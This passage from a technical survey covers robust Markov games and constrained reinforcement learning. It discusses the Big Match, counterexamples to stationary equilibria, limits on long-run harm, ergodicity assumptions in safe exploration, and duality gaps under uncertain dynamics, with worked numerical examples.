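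Valuing an unfinished game at 1/2 is nearly correct because player 1 never falls more than $M$ points behind while play goes on. Allowing for this gives a guarantee for the average over the first $T$ steps against every policy of player 2, including policies with memory:

$$\frac{M}{2(M+1)}-\frac{M}{2T}.$$

A larger $M$ raises the long-run guarantee but lowers the guarantee for early steps. The long-run guarantee is 0.45 for $M=9$ and 0.495 for $M=99$, but the guarantee for $M=99$ is the lower of the two until step 1,000, when both are 0.4455.

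Tracking the time instead of a score does not work. If player 1's stopping probabilities depend only on the time, the chance of a stop later than step $t$ shrinks to 0 as $t$ grows. Player 2 can predict "stop" until that chance is below 1% and "continue" from then on. Player 1 then gets a permanent reward of 1 with a probability below 1% and otherwise averages 0. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman note in *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* that policies with only a finite memory do no better. However, Kwon and colleagues report a proof that combining the two is enough in absorbing games, where a finite memory whose updating rule depends on the time can come arbitrarily close to the best guarantee.

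Mertens and Neyman extended the positive result to every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. Each such game has a value that both players can guarantee, up to any small error, in all sufficiently long runs. Renault explains that a player following Mertens and Neyman's policy acts at each step as if rewards were discounted, and adjusts the discount factor based on the results so far. The player becomes more patient after good rewards and seeks reward sooner after bad ones. The theorem covers games with a single known kernel. With several admissible kernels, the game is no longer zero-sum, so the theorem does not apply directly.

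### The counterexample in Roch and Wang's appendix

Roch and Wang state as a lemma that at least one zero-sum robust Markov game has no stationary robust equilibrium. The Big Match proves the lemma, but the example in their appendix does not appear to. The recalculation below is not from a published source, but it is short enough to check by hand.

Their game is the earlier multichain example, in which player 1 receives 1 for ever in the good state and 0 for ever in the bad one. Each player chooses action 1 or 2 at the start. Different choices lead to the bad state. Under the first kernel, two 1s lead to the good state for certain, and two 2s lead there with probability $\varepsilon$, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. The second kernel swaps these two probabilities. If the players choose action 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the chances of reaching the good state are

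$$u_1=pq+\varepsilon(1-p)(1-q),\qquad u_2=\varepsilon pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

Player 1's worst case is $U=\min(u_1,u_2)$. The appendix assigns player 2 the payoff $-U$ and correctly proves that the resulting game has no equilibrium. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, player 1 can guarantee only 0.1, while player 2 cannot hold player 1 below 0.167. However, player 2 loses when player 1 reaches the good state, so the worst kernel for player 2 is the one that makes this more likely, and player 2's worst-case payoff should be $-\max(u_1,u_2)$, not $-U$. The paper's main text defines each player's worst case separately, in this way.

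With separate worst cases, $p=q=1/2$ is an equilibrium. If either player chooses 1/2, then $u_1+u_2=(1+\varepsilon)/2$ whatever the other does. For $\varepsilon=0.2$ the sum is 0.6, so player 1 can't raise the smaller of $u_1$ and $u_2$ above 0.3, and player 2 can't lower the larger below 0.3. At $p=q=1/2$, both are 0.3. If player 1 moves to $p=0.6$, the two values become 0.34 and 0.26, and player 1's worst case drops to 0.26.

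The two kernels also do not form a rectangular set, which the paper assumes throughout. A rectangular set containing both would also contain a kernel in which the players reach the good state with probability only $\varepsilon$ whether they both choose 1 or both choose 2, and another in which they reach it for certain in either case. Over the smallest such set, $p=q=1/2$ is an equilibrium under either definition of player 2's payoff. The payoffs in the table are for $\varepsilon=0.2$.

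| Uncertainty set | Player 2's payoff | Stationary equilibrium | Payoffs of players 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two printed kernels | Minus player 1's worst case | None | – |
| The two printed kernels | Own worst case | $p=q=1/2$ | 0.3 and −0.3 |
| Smallest rectangular set | Minus player 1's worst case | $p=q=1/2$ | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| Smallest rectangular set | Own worst case | $p=q=1/2$ | 0.1 and −0.5 |

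The error affects only the example. The Big Match has three states and two actions per player, like the printed game. It has only one kernel, so the two definitions of player 2's payoff coincide. The existence theorems for irreducible and weakly communicating games don't use the lemma.

### A single agent against unknown dynamics

A single agent can face the same difficulty when the environment replaces player 2. Grand-Clément and colleagues turn the Big Match into a decision problem with one unknown number $y$ between 0 and 1. Continuing earns 1 with probability $y$ per step, while stopping fixes the reward permanently at 1 with probability $1-y$ and at 0 otherwise. Because $y$ affects both actions, the uncertainty set is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. Every stationary policy still guarantees only 0. But if $y$ stays constant, the agent can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a fair coin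 once at the start to decide whether to stop immediately or continue forever. Stopping earns $1-y$ on average and continuing earns $y$, so the expected reward is 1/2 for every $y$.

If $y$ can change during the run, this policy guarantees 0, since $y$ might be 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. The agent then needs a policy like Blackwell and Ferguson's. So the earlier finding that changing dynamics do not worsen the worst case holds for stationary policies but can fail for policies that use time or memory. Even when the dynamics are constant, a policy that depends only on time and the current state may not be enough. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) analyses a variant of the Big Match in which no such policy is nearly optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, although a simple policy that uses more of the history is.

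With an (s,a)-rectangular set, where nature moves last, nature would always predict correctly in the Big Match, so no policy, with or without memory, could guarantee more than 0. Grand-Clément and colleagues' theorem that a stationary deterministic policy is optimal for closed (s,a)-rectangular sets also depends on nature moving last. If each row's set has finitely many corner points, the problem is a game of perfect information, and Liggett and Lippman showed in 1969 that such games have optimal stationary deterministic policies. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) credits the 1969 paper with a stronger result, that one pair of policies can be optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

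For other closed sets, the proof relies on there being only finitely many stationary deterministic policies. Grand-Clément and colleagues take one nearly worst kernel for each policy and build a smaller rectangular set from the rows of these kernels. This set has finitely many corner points and almost the same worst cases, so the first result applies. They also prove that the guarantee stays the same if nature may react to the whole history, and that it is the same under all the usual definitions of the long-run average. Computing such a policy efficiently is a long-standing open problem.

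For s-rectangular sets, an optimal policy may not exist. In an example adapted from the literature, an agent either waits or jumps at each step, and a number $p$ between 0 and 1 is unknown. Jumping leads to a permanent reward of 1 with probability $p$ and a permanent reward of 0 otherwise. Waiting leads to the permanent reward of 1 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that jumps with probability 0.01 per step guarantees 0.99, and one that jumps with probability 0.001 guarantees 0.999. An agent that never jumps guarantees only 0, because if $p=1$ it waits forever. The guarantee can therefore come arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, and the closer it is, the longer the agent may have to wait for the reward to begin.

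Even an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set may contain no worst kernel. In another example from Grand-Clément and colleagues, a process leaves its starting state with probability $\alpha$ per step, moves to either a harmless state or a harmful one, and then stays there. The uncertainty set allows every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and limits the chance of moving to the harmful state to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ per step. For $\alpha>0$, the process can therefore end in the harmful state with probability up to $1-\alpha$, which is 0.99 for $\alpha=0.01$ and 0.9999 for $\alpha=0.0001$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the worst long-run share of harmful time approaches 1, but no kernel in the set attains 1, because at $\alpha=0$ the process never leaves its starting state and does no harm. They prove that this can't happen if the set has finitely many corner points, as interval sets and $L_1$ balls do, or if, under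 every policy and kernel, there is only one group of states in which the process can end up.

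## Safety constraints as limits on long-run cost

Unlike the guarantees so far, which set a lower bound on each agent's reward, a safety constraint sets an upper bound on a separate cost that measures harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard model for a single agent, called a constrained Markov decision process. Every step produces a reward and one or more costs, and the agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping each expected cost below its limit.

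### Why harm gets its own limit

Maximising reward minus a fixed penalty for each unit of harm does not always single out the best policy within a limit on long-run harm. Take the corridor with one robot and known probabilities, and suppose the warehouse allows jams 15% of the time. Always driving slowly earns 0.773 per step and leaves the corridor jammed 9.1% of the time, while always driving fast earns 0.800 and leaves it jammed 20% of the time. If the penalty per jammed step is below 0.25, driving fast scores better but breaks the limit, and if it is above 0.25, driving slowly scores better but gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. The best policy within the limit drives fast on a random 51% of clear steps and earns 0.7875. A penalty of exactly 0.25 makes this policy optimal, but it makes every other mixture of speeds optimal too.

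*ReLOAD* (2023) calls this the "scalarization fallacy". Every ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but a constrained one may not. Randomisation isn't needed when the limit is extreme, such as 0.2 in the corridor, which the fast policy meets without any penalty. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighting of the rewards leads to the desired policy.

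A penalty on the excess over the limit works better than a penalty on every jam, but its shape matters. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties typically reproduce the constraint exactly only as their coefficient goes to infinity, while some penalties with a kink do so at a finite coefficient. In the corridor, a penalty of $\rho$ times the squared excess leaves the share of jams at $0.15+0.125/\rho$, which is above the limit for any finite $\rho$. A penalty of $\rho$ times the excess itself gives exactly 0.15 once $\rho$ is above 0.25. That threshold depends on the dynamics, falling to 0.05 if jams clear with probability 0.4 and rising to 0.45 if they clear with probability 0.6, so an operator who is unsure of the kernel can't be sure how large the coefficient must be. A huge coefficient would cover every case in theory, but *Safe Value Functions* (2021) warns that it may cause poor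 exploration and numerical trouble.

Worst-case planning gives another reason for a separate limit. Suppose the harm consists of near misses with staff, at a cost of 0.3 for each step of fast driving. Both robots always drive fast, $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6. With a moderate penalty, the worst kernel for the penalised reward is the one with the most jams, because the robots earn least there. They also drive least under that kernel, so the average cost is 0.171, compared with 0.257 under the kernel with the fewest jams. If the limit is 0.2, the robots meet it under the worst kernel for the penalised reward but exceed it under the other admissible kernel. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) point out in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, the worst kernels for the reward and for the constraint can differ, so the two worst cases don't combine into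 the worst case of a single weighted reward.

*Position* (2025), a paper about deep learning, also argues that limits are better for accountability than penalties, because raising a limit visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes it just as much but can look like routine tuning.

### Four kinds of limit

Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$, between 0 and 1, and let $d$ be the limit. The average cost along a single run is

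$$\bar c=\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}c_t .$$

The upper limit is the pessimistic choice for a cost, as the lower limit is for a reward. In the table, the joint policy is fixed, $B$ is a set of forbidden states, and $\delta$ is a tolerated probability of failure.

| Limit on | Quantity under kernel $P$ | Requirement for one kernel | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average cost | $C_P=\limsup_{n}\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\sum_{t<n}c_t\big]$ | $C_P\le d$ | $\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}C_P\le d$ |
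| Average along each run | $R_P=\Pr_P(\bar c\le d)$ | $R_P\ge 1-\delta$ | $\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}R_P\ge 1-\delta$ |
| Discounted cost | $D_P=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c_t\big]$ | $D_P\le d$ | $\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}D_P\le d$ |
| Entering forbidden states | $E_P=\Pr_P(S_t\in B\text{ for some }t)$ | $E_P=0$ | $\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}E_P=0$ |

Wang, Miao and Zou introduce the robust version for discounted quantities. In their example, a drone's battery lasts in the simulator but runs out in the real world, and the drone crashes. They require the worst-case utility to be at least some threshold, which becomes an upper limit on cost if cost is defined as 1 minus utility. The other robust versions in the table follow the same pattern.

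Kushwaha and colleagues list rules that must hold at every step, including a maximum torque for a robot arm, a minimum distance between cars and an altitude range for a drone. Exceeding the torque limit even once can damage the arm permanently. Such a rule holds robustly only if every admissible kernel gives every path into $B$ probability zero, so all that matters is which transition probabilities can be above zero. A total variation ball of positive radius allows a positive probability of moving to every state, so no policy can robustly avoid any state unless the modeller rules out the dangerous transitions.

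Some of these limits imply others. If the average cost is at most $d$ on almost every run, the expected average cost is also at most $d$. A discounted limit of zero is equivalent to never incurring any cost, but an average limit of zero is much weaker.

### What each limit permits

Any finite number of accidents adds nothing to the long-run average cost, and neither does an infinite number if the accidents become rare enough. Suppose a machine has an accident at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It has 1,000 accidents in the first million steps, but its long-run average cost is 0 on every run, so a limit on each run's average doesn't rule them out either. A stationary policy can't produce this pattern in a model with finitely many states and a fixed transition kernel, because the system either keeps returning to the accident state at a positive rate or eventually stops visiting it. A limit on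 discounted cost counts early accidents but gives late ones almost no weight.

An agent can also meet a limit on the expected average cost while some of its runs exceed that limit. Suppose it tosses a fair coin at the start and then follows either a policy with an average cost of 0 or one with an average cost of 0.5. It meets a limit of 0.25 in expectation, yet half its runs have a long-run average of 0.5. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, give a similar example of a file server that gives each user a connection of 2,000 kB/s with probability 0.2 and one of 20 kB/s otherwise. The average of 416 kB/s is useful to the server's operator, but no user ever gets that speed. They recommend using the expectation to judge many copies of a system and the average along each run to judge one particular copy.

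Two robots in the corridor reach the limit of 0.15 in different ways. The first chooses its speed anew at every clear step, driving fast with probability 0.51. The second chooses once, at the start, and drives fast for ever with probability 0.54. Both have an expected share of jams of 0.15 and earn 0.7875. The share is 0.15 in almost every run of the first robot, but 0.20 in 54% of the second robot's runs.

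According to Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, the gap disappears if a fixed stationary policy leads to the same recurrent group of states from every start, because almost every run then has the expected average. For stationary policies in an irreducible game, the two kinds of average limit therefore coincide under every admissible kernel. They may differ in a weakly communicating game. If nobody presses the button in the gated warehouse, for example, a randomly chosen starting side has the same effect as the coin. Baumann and colleagues stress that maximising average reward doesn't remove the problem, because the usual criterion is still an expectation. An agent can also have both kinds of limit at once. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, maximise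 the expected average while requiring that a run's average stay above a threshold with a given probability. For a known kernel, their algorithms decide in time polynomial in the size of the model whether this is possible.

Uncertain dynamics give the agent another way to meet a limit on expected cost without making any run safer. Suppose the agent at the fork must choose one road permanently, and only the bad road does harm. Choosing by coin toss halves the worst-case expected cost, but half the runs still take the bad road.

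If a harmful state has no way out and costs 1 per step, the expected average cost is the probability of ever entering it, just as the average reward in the multichain example was the probability of reaching the good state. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) reports that Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk in a similar way. With such a state, a limit of 0.01 allows one run in a hundred to end in permanent harm, whether the harm starts after ten steps or ten million.

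Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route takes 10 but carries a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and is certain to be destroyed eventually. Its long-run average reward is therefore 0, compared with 4 points per step on the safe route. Any constant risk per trip, however small, has the same result. On an endless run, a limit of 0.01 therefore permits only risks that stop, such as a single dangerous crossing, or that shrink fast enough for their total to stay small.

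The result also depends on how the modeller records the harm. If the robot's destruction has a cost of 1 when it happens and 0 afterwards, the average cost is 0 and the constraint has no effect. The cost has to continue for as long as the harm does. The same method turns any rule against entering $B$ into a limit on average cost. The modeller adds a permanent record of whether the process has entered $B$ to the state, and assigns a cost of 1 to every step after it has. The expected average cost then equals the probability of ever entering $B$. However, because the record is permanent, the game can never return to its earlier states once the process has entered $B$.

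### What irreducibility and weak communication exclude

Under any stationary joint policy, an irreducible game keeps returning to every state, so no such policy can avoid a particular state forever, even when the kernel is known. A policy with memory can't avoid it either, because that would require a set of safe states where the agents always have a joint action certain to keep them in the set. Choosing that action in each state would be a stationary policy that avoids the harmful state, which irreducibility rules out.

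Some weakly communicating games allow avoidance. In the gated warehouse, for example, the robots can stay on the left for ever by never pressing the button. But the assumption excludes accidents that are both avoidable and irreversible. An accident state with no way out can't be one of the states that the process always leaves for good, so it must belong to the main group, whose states can all reach one another. If some joint policy avoids the accident for ever, that policy keeps returning to at least one safe state, which must therefore also belong to the main group. The process would then have to be able to get from the accident back to that safe state, which is impossible because the accident state has no way out.

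Roch and Wang require each agent to be able to connect the states of the main group on its own, so if one of those states is harmful, any single agent can cause the harm. It can do so unintentionally, because an agent that picks all its actions at random will eventually take a sequence that leads there. Suppose staff work on the right-hand side of the gated warehouse. The two robots together can keep the gate pointing left, but neither can guarantee this if the other presses the button at random.

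The conditions that exclude the Big Match therefore also exclude every game with a permanent accident that careful agents could avoid, so the existence theorems don't apply to the games in which strict avoidance matters most.

### Ergodicity and repairable harm

Researchers in safe exploration, which studies how an agent can learn about its environment without causing damage, have criticised such assumptions for years. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) complained that ergodicity is presented as "a harmless technical assumption" but "rarely holds in interesting practical problems". They use ergodicity to mean that every state can be reached from every other under some policy, so any mistake can eventually be corrected. This condition is weaker than irreducibility and close to weak communication. Their counterexample is a robot helicopter, which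 can't recover from a crash by itself.

Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe at level $\delta$ if, when the system is recalled at a random time, it can return to its home state with probability at least $\delta$. They work with a probability distribution over kernels instead of a worst case, and they show that replacing the distribution with the average kernel can make an unsafe policy look safe. Deciding whether a policy with the required safety level exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. A robust version would need one return policy that works under every admissible kernel. If the way back goes through one state under one kernel and a different state under another, an agent that doesn't know which kernel is true may be stranded.

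Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, go further and suggest that the ergodicity assumption may have led research on safe exploration "entirely astray". They consider agents that are guaranteed, in any environment with computable probabilities, to approach the best performance still achievable from their current position. If no course of action in the true environment yields nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation because a capable agent would have to lose a great many options to reach it.

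The proof relies on such an agent having to keep trying every sequence of actions. If it stopped trying one, it would perform badly in a possible environment where one more attempt brings maximal reward for ever. If each attempt at some sequence has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1% and keeps falling towards zero as the attempts continue. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and consults the mentor less and less.

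This theorem doesn't apply to an agent that receives its uncertainty set in advance and doesn't need to explore. But someone has to collect the data for that set, and estimating a dangerous action's transition probabilities from observations requires taking that action many times. This looks harmless under irreducibility, because the learner can always return and try again.

The best reply to these criticisms is that limits on frequency suit harms that people can repair. A jam delays deliveries and then clears, and no policy can prevent jams altogether, so it is sensible to limit the share of jammed time. Moldovan and Abbeel's criterion rules out no policy in this case because, as they note, every policy is safe at every level when the environment is certain to be ergodic. The remaining task is to control how often the harm occurs and how long it lasts.

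The reply holds only if the repair undoes the harm itself. Suppose a robot crashes with probability 0.001 per step, and a replacement arrives after ten steps on average. The replacement can make the model irreducible, with a robot out of service about 1% of the time. For an owner who cares only about the cost of robots and delays, this describes the loss well. If each crash also injures a bystander, the model returns to its original state even though the injury remains. A limit on average cost then limits the rate of injuries, which in this example is about 99 per 100,000 steps.

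Another option is to rule out the irreversible accident before applying the theory. Baumann and colleagues mention single-agent work that keeps the agent out of states from which it cannot return and lets it explore only the ergodic remainder. With an uncertainty set, this means forbidding every action that could lead to the accident under at least one admissible kernel. In a game, the accident may require a combination of actions. If two robots collide only when both drive fast, forbidding that combination leaves a game in which one robot's permitted speeds depend on the other's simultaneous choice. To restore an ordinary Markov game, the designer has to forbid at least one robot from driving fast, whatever the other does.

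## A single agent with a worst-case constraint

No other agent's simultaneous choice affects a single robot, so its designer can forbid dangerous actions one state at a time. A limit on how often harm occurs is harder to handle, because that frequency depends on the whole policy. If the kernel is known, a linear programme finds the best policy within such a limit. If the kernel is known only to lie in an uncertainty set, the same problem can become intractable, and the guarantees for two of the main methods have had to be weakened or withdrawn.

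### The linear programme for a known kernel

The linear programme doesn't search over policies directly. Its unknowns are frequencies: $x(s,a)$ is the long-run share of steps at which the process is in state $s$ and the agent takes action $a$. Researchers call this table an occupation measure or a visitation distribution. For an irreducible model with reward $r$, cost $c$ and limit $d$, the programme is

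$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a}x(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s',$$

$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)=1,\qquad \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le d .$$

The balance equations require the process to enter each state as often as it leaves. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability that the policy chooses $a$ in that state.

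For one robot in the corridor, with jams allowed 15% of the time, the solution is to drive slowly on 41.7% of steps, drive fast on 43.3% and wait in a jam on 15%. This is the policy from the previous section, in which the robot drives fast on 51% of clear steps ($0.433/0.85$).

The programme also shows how much randomisation a policy needs. A linear programme has an optimal solution with no more non-zero unknowns than independent conditions. With $S$ states, this programme has $S$ independent equations plus one condition for each limit. Every state needs at least one action, so each limit adds at most one extra action. With a single limit, some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic elsewhere.

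The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The discounted version of the programme weights step $t$ by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and adds the starting distribution to the balance equations.

### Why a price on harm works

Many learning algorithms avoid the linear programme and put a price on violations instead. For a policy $\pi$ with average reward $g^\pi$ and average cost $C^\pi$, the priced score, or Lagrangian, is

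$$L(\pi,\lambda)=g^{\pi}-\lambda\,(C^{\pi}-d),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

Once the multiplier $\lambda$ is fixed, the agent chooses the best policy in an ordinary decision process. Minimizing the resulting score over $\lambda$ gives $\min_\lambda\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, which is always at least the best reward achievable within the limit. Strong duality means that the two are equal.

When the kernel is known, the proof starts by writing the average reward and average cost as sums weighted by the same frequencies $x$. The Lagrangian is therefore the average of a single combined reward, $r-\lambda(c-d)$.

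The achievable pairs of cost and reward must also form a convex set, and they do because averaging two frequency tables gives the table of some stationary policy.

Finally, Wang and colleagues list Slater's condition, which requires that some policy meet the constraint by a positive margin. A straight line touches the convex set at the best pair within the limit, with the whole set on or below it. The line's slope is the right Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, and Slater's condition ensures that it is finite. With finitely many states and actions, linear programming theory gives the same result as long as at least one policy meets the limit.

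In the corridor, the achievable pairs lie on a straight line. Its slope is the penalty of 0.25 from the previous section, at which every mixture of speeds has the same score.

### What an uncertainty set changes

The robust problem is to maximise the worst-case reward over all robustly feasible policies, which keep the constraint under every kernel in the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} g_P^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P} C_P^{\pi}\le d .$$

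The proof can still work when the dynamics are uncertain. If the corridor's probabilities lie in intervals, the kernel with the most frequent and longest jams gives the lowest reward and the most jammed time, whatever the robot does. The designer can therefore solve the linear programme for that kernel, and strong duality holds.

The proof fails when different kernels are worst for reward and for cost. The combined score then adds a reward under one kernel to a cost under another, and no single kernel produces that sum. The near misses in the previous section were an example, because fewer jams meant more fast driving.

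The set of frequency tables that policies produce under their worst-case kernels can also fail to be convex. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample, and a smaller one is easy to check. A dispatcher sends a robot to aisle 1 with a probability known only to lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and otherwise to aisle 2, where it earns 0.5. In aisle 1 it earns 1 if it drives fast and 0 if it drives slowly. The worst probability of aisle 1 is 0.25 for a robot that always drives fast and 0.75 for one that always drives slowly. Averaging their two frequency tables puts the robot in aisle 1 on half its trips, driving fast on a quarter of those visits. No policy produces this table, because a robot that drives fast on a quarter of its aisle 1 visits earns an average of only 0.25 there, so its worst kernel sends it to aisle 1 on 75% of trips.

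This removes a premise of the usual proof without showing that strong duality fails. Wang and colleagues claim only that it may not hold.

### A positive duality gap

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where strong duality fails. The model has two states and two actions, and can stand for a machine that is either working or being inspected. Each working step earns a reward of 1. At each working step the agent may request an inspection, which takes place at the next step with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After an inspection, the machine returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5, and the constraint sets a minimum discounted amount of inspection. Since every step is either work or inspection, this is equivalent to an upper limit on the discounted amount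 of work.

Work therefore counts as both the reward and the cost. The worst-case probability that a request succeeds is 0.75 for the reward and 0.25 for the constraint. These worst cases are the same for every policy, so the set of frequency tables is convex under each one separately. The example violates only the assumption that the reward and the cost share a transition kernel.

The theorem is correct, but the printed numbers are wrong. Ma and colleagues set the required inspection at 1 and report a gap of 21/22. Under their formulas, even a machine that requests inspection at every opportunity is guaranteed only 2/9, so no policy meets the requirement. The gap also has the wrong sign, because it puts the constrained value above the penalized one.

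In this example, worst-case inspection must be at least 0.1. If the machine requests inspection with probability $b$ per working step, its worst-case reward is $16/(8+3b)$ and its worst-case inspection is $2b/(8+b)$. The table gives three policies and their scores at a Lagrange multiplier of 27/11 (about 2.455), the value that minimises the best score.

| Probability of a request | Worst-case reward | Worst-case inspection | Score at price 2.455 |
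|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 8/19, about 0.421 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The best stationary policy that satisfies the constraint earns 19/11, or 1.727, while the Lagrangian relaxation has value 193/110, or 1.755. The gap is 3/110, about 0.027. If $v$ is the worst-case inspection, the worst-case reward is $3/(1+v)-1$, a curve that lies below the straight line between its endpoints. With a known kernel, reward and inspection would add up to 2, so the curve would be a straight line.

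The 1.6% gap is small but has a considerable effect on which policy is chosen. The highest-scoring policy never requests inspection at prices below 2.455 and always requests it at prices above that. No price makes the policy that requests inspection with probability 0.421 score highest. At a price of about 2.48, small changes to this policy barely affect the score, but every other policy scores higher.

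Strong duality also fails with long-run averages instead of discounting. Under the same requirement of 0.1, the best stationary policy earns 0.750, while the dual problem has value 11/14, or about 0.786. The gap remains in an irreducible model. If each working step carries a known probability of 0.01 that a machine is inspected without making a request, the model is irreducible and the two values are 0.757 and 0.792.

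### Drawing a policy by lot

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* that strong duality holds under Slater's condition if the agent may pick a deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it until the end. They define the value of this random choice as the average of the policies' worst-case values. Every point on the line between two achievable pairs of reward and constraint values is then also achievable, which restores convexity.

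This is consistent with the work of Ma and colleagues, who let the agent randomise at each step but not draw a whole policy at random. In the inspection example, a machine that draws "always request" with probability 0.45 and "never request" otherwise has a worst-case reward of 1.755 and a worst-case inspection of 0.1. Drawing a policy this way closes the gap, but the constraint holds only on average over the draw. In 55% of episodes the machine never requests an inspection. On an endless run the draw happens only once, so a machine that drew "never request" would never be inspected.

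For long-run averages, an agent that keeps track of time can do better. Suppose the machine alternates between equally long blocks of steps, always requesting inspection in one block and never in the next. When the blocks are long, its worst-case average reward approaches $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac{11}{14}$, and its worst-case share of inspection approaches 0.1. It reaches the value of the priced problem on every run, without a lottery. This calculation is not from either paper, but it shows that the gap under the average criterion comes from restricting the machine to stationary policies. For a single agent with a known irreducible kernel, that restriction does not lower the optimal value. The same alternation works in other irreducible models, because the effect of each switch dies out and is negligible over a long block.

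Strong duality alone doesn't provide an algorithm, because one must still find the best policy for each Lagrange multiplier. Zhang and colleagues do this efficiently for contamination sets. If the model has a failure state with zero value for both reward and constraint, the worst kernel for each moves to that state, and the known-kernel proof applies again. They prove that the usual method of improving the action in each state separately does not work for general uncertainty sets.

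### Policy gradients and the epigraph method

For general sets, the main remaining way to improve a priced score is policy gradient, which repeatedly makes the small change in the policy's probabilities that raises the score fastest. This method can get stuck. In the inspection example with a price of 2.2, a machine that always requests inspection scores 1.723. Never requesting would score 1.780, but policy gradient doesn't reach that policy from always requesting, because requesting slightly less often lowers the score.

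In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) prove that such traps exist for every discount factor between 0 and 1, even with only two admissible kernels. An action that improves the objective under one kernel worsens the constraint under the other, and the two gradients cancel. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trapped policy's total priced cost can be at least 1.69 above the best policy's, where the objective cost ranges from 0 to 10. Wang and colleagues change the policy and price together in small steps. They prove that their method approaches a stationary point and that the resulting policy is feasible, but not that it is optimal.

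The epigraph method doesn't need a Lagrange multiplier. It turns the objective into another constraint, a minimum worst-case reward, and finds the highest minimum that some policy can meet along with the safety constraints. In the inspection example, a worst-case reward of at least 1.70 requires a request probability of at most 0.471, and the safety constraint requires at least 0.421, so some policy meets both. A reward of at least 1.75 would require a probability of at most 0.381, which violates the safety constraint. Repeatedly halving the interval between achievable and unachievable targets leads to 1.727 and the correct policy.

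For each target, the method must find the policy whose largest violation is smallest. It uses policy gradient, and each step improves only the requirement that the current policy violates most. Kitamura and colleagues originally proved that this search cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy, and concluded that their algorithm was the first guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy.

Their paper now opens with an erratum withdrawing that guarantee. The proof replaced a set with its convex hull, which also contains all weighted averages of the set's members, and assumed that a certain minimum stayed the same. A small example shows that the minimum can change. One player picks $y$ to be $-1$ or $1$, aiming to minimise $xy$, and a second player then picks $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ to maximise it. The second player always gets 1, but if the first player may also pick the average, 0, the second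 gets 0.

The difficulty lies in the problem itself as well as in the proof. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that some robust decision processes have suboptimal local optima even without constraints. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that deciding whether a robustly feasible policy exists is NP-hard, even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. In its construction, each of many costs has a different worst first transition, so one policy must do well in many separate environments, and finding such a policy is equivalent to solving a logic puzzle. The number of costs grows with the size of the puzzle, so the construction doesn't settle how hard the problem is with one safety constraint.

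Checking a given policy is much easier than finding the best one. For the usual rectangular sets, the designer can use the row-by-row calculation to find each cost's worst case separately, then compare it with the limit. A search that gets stuck may return a poor policy or miss a feasible one, but this check keeps the designer from accepting an unsafe policy as safe.

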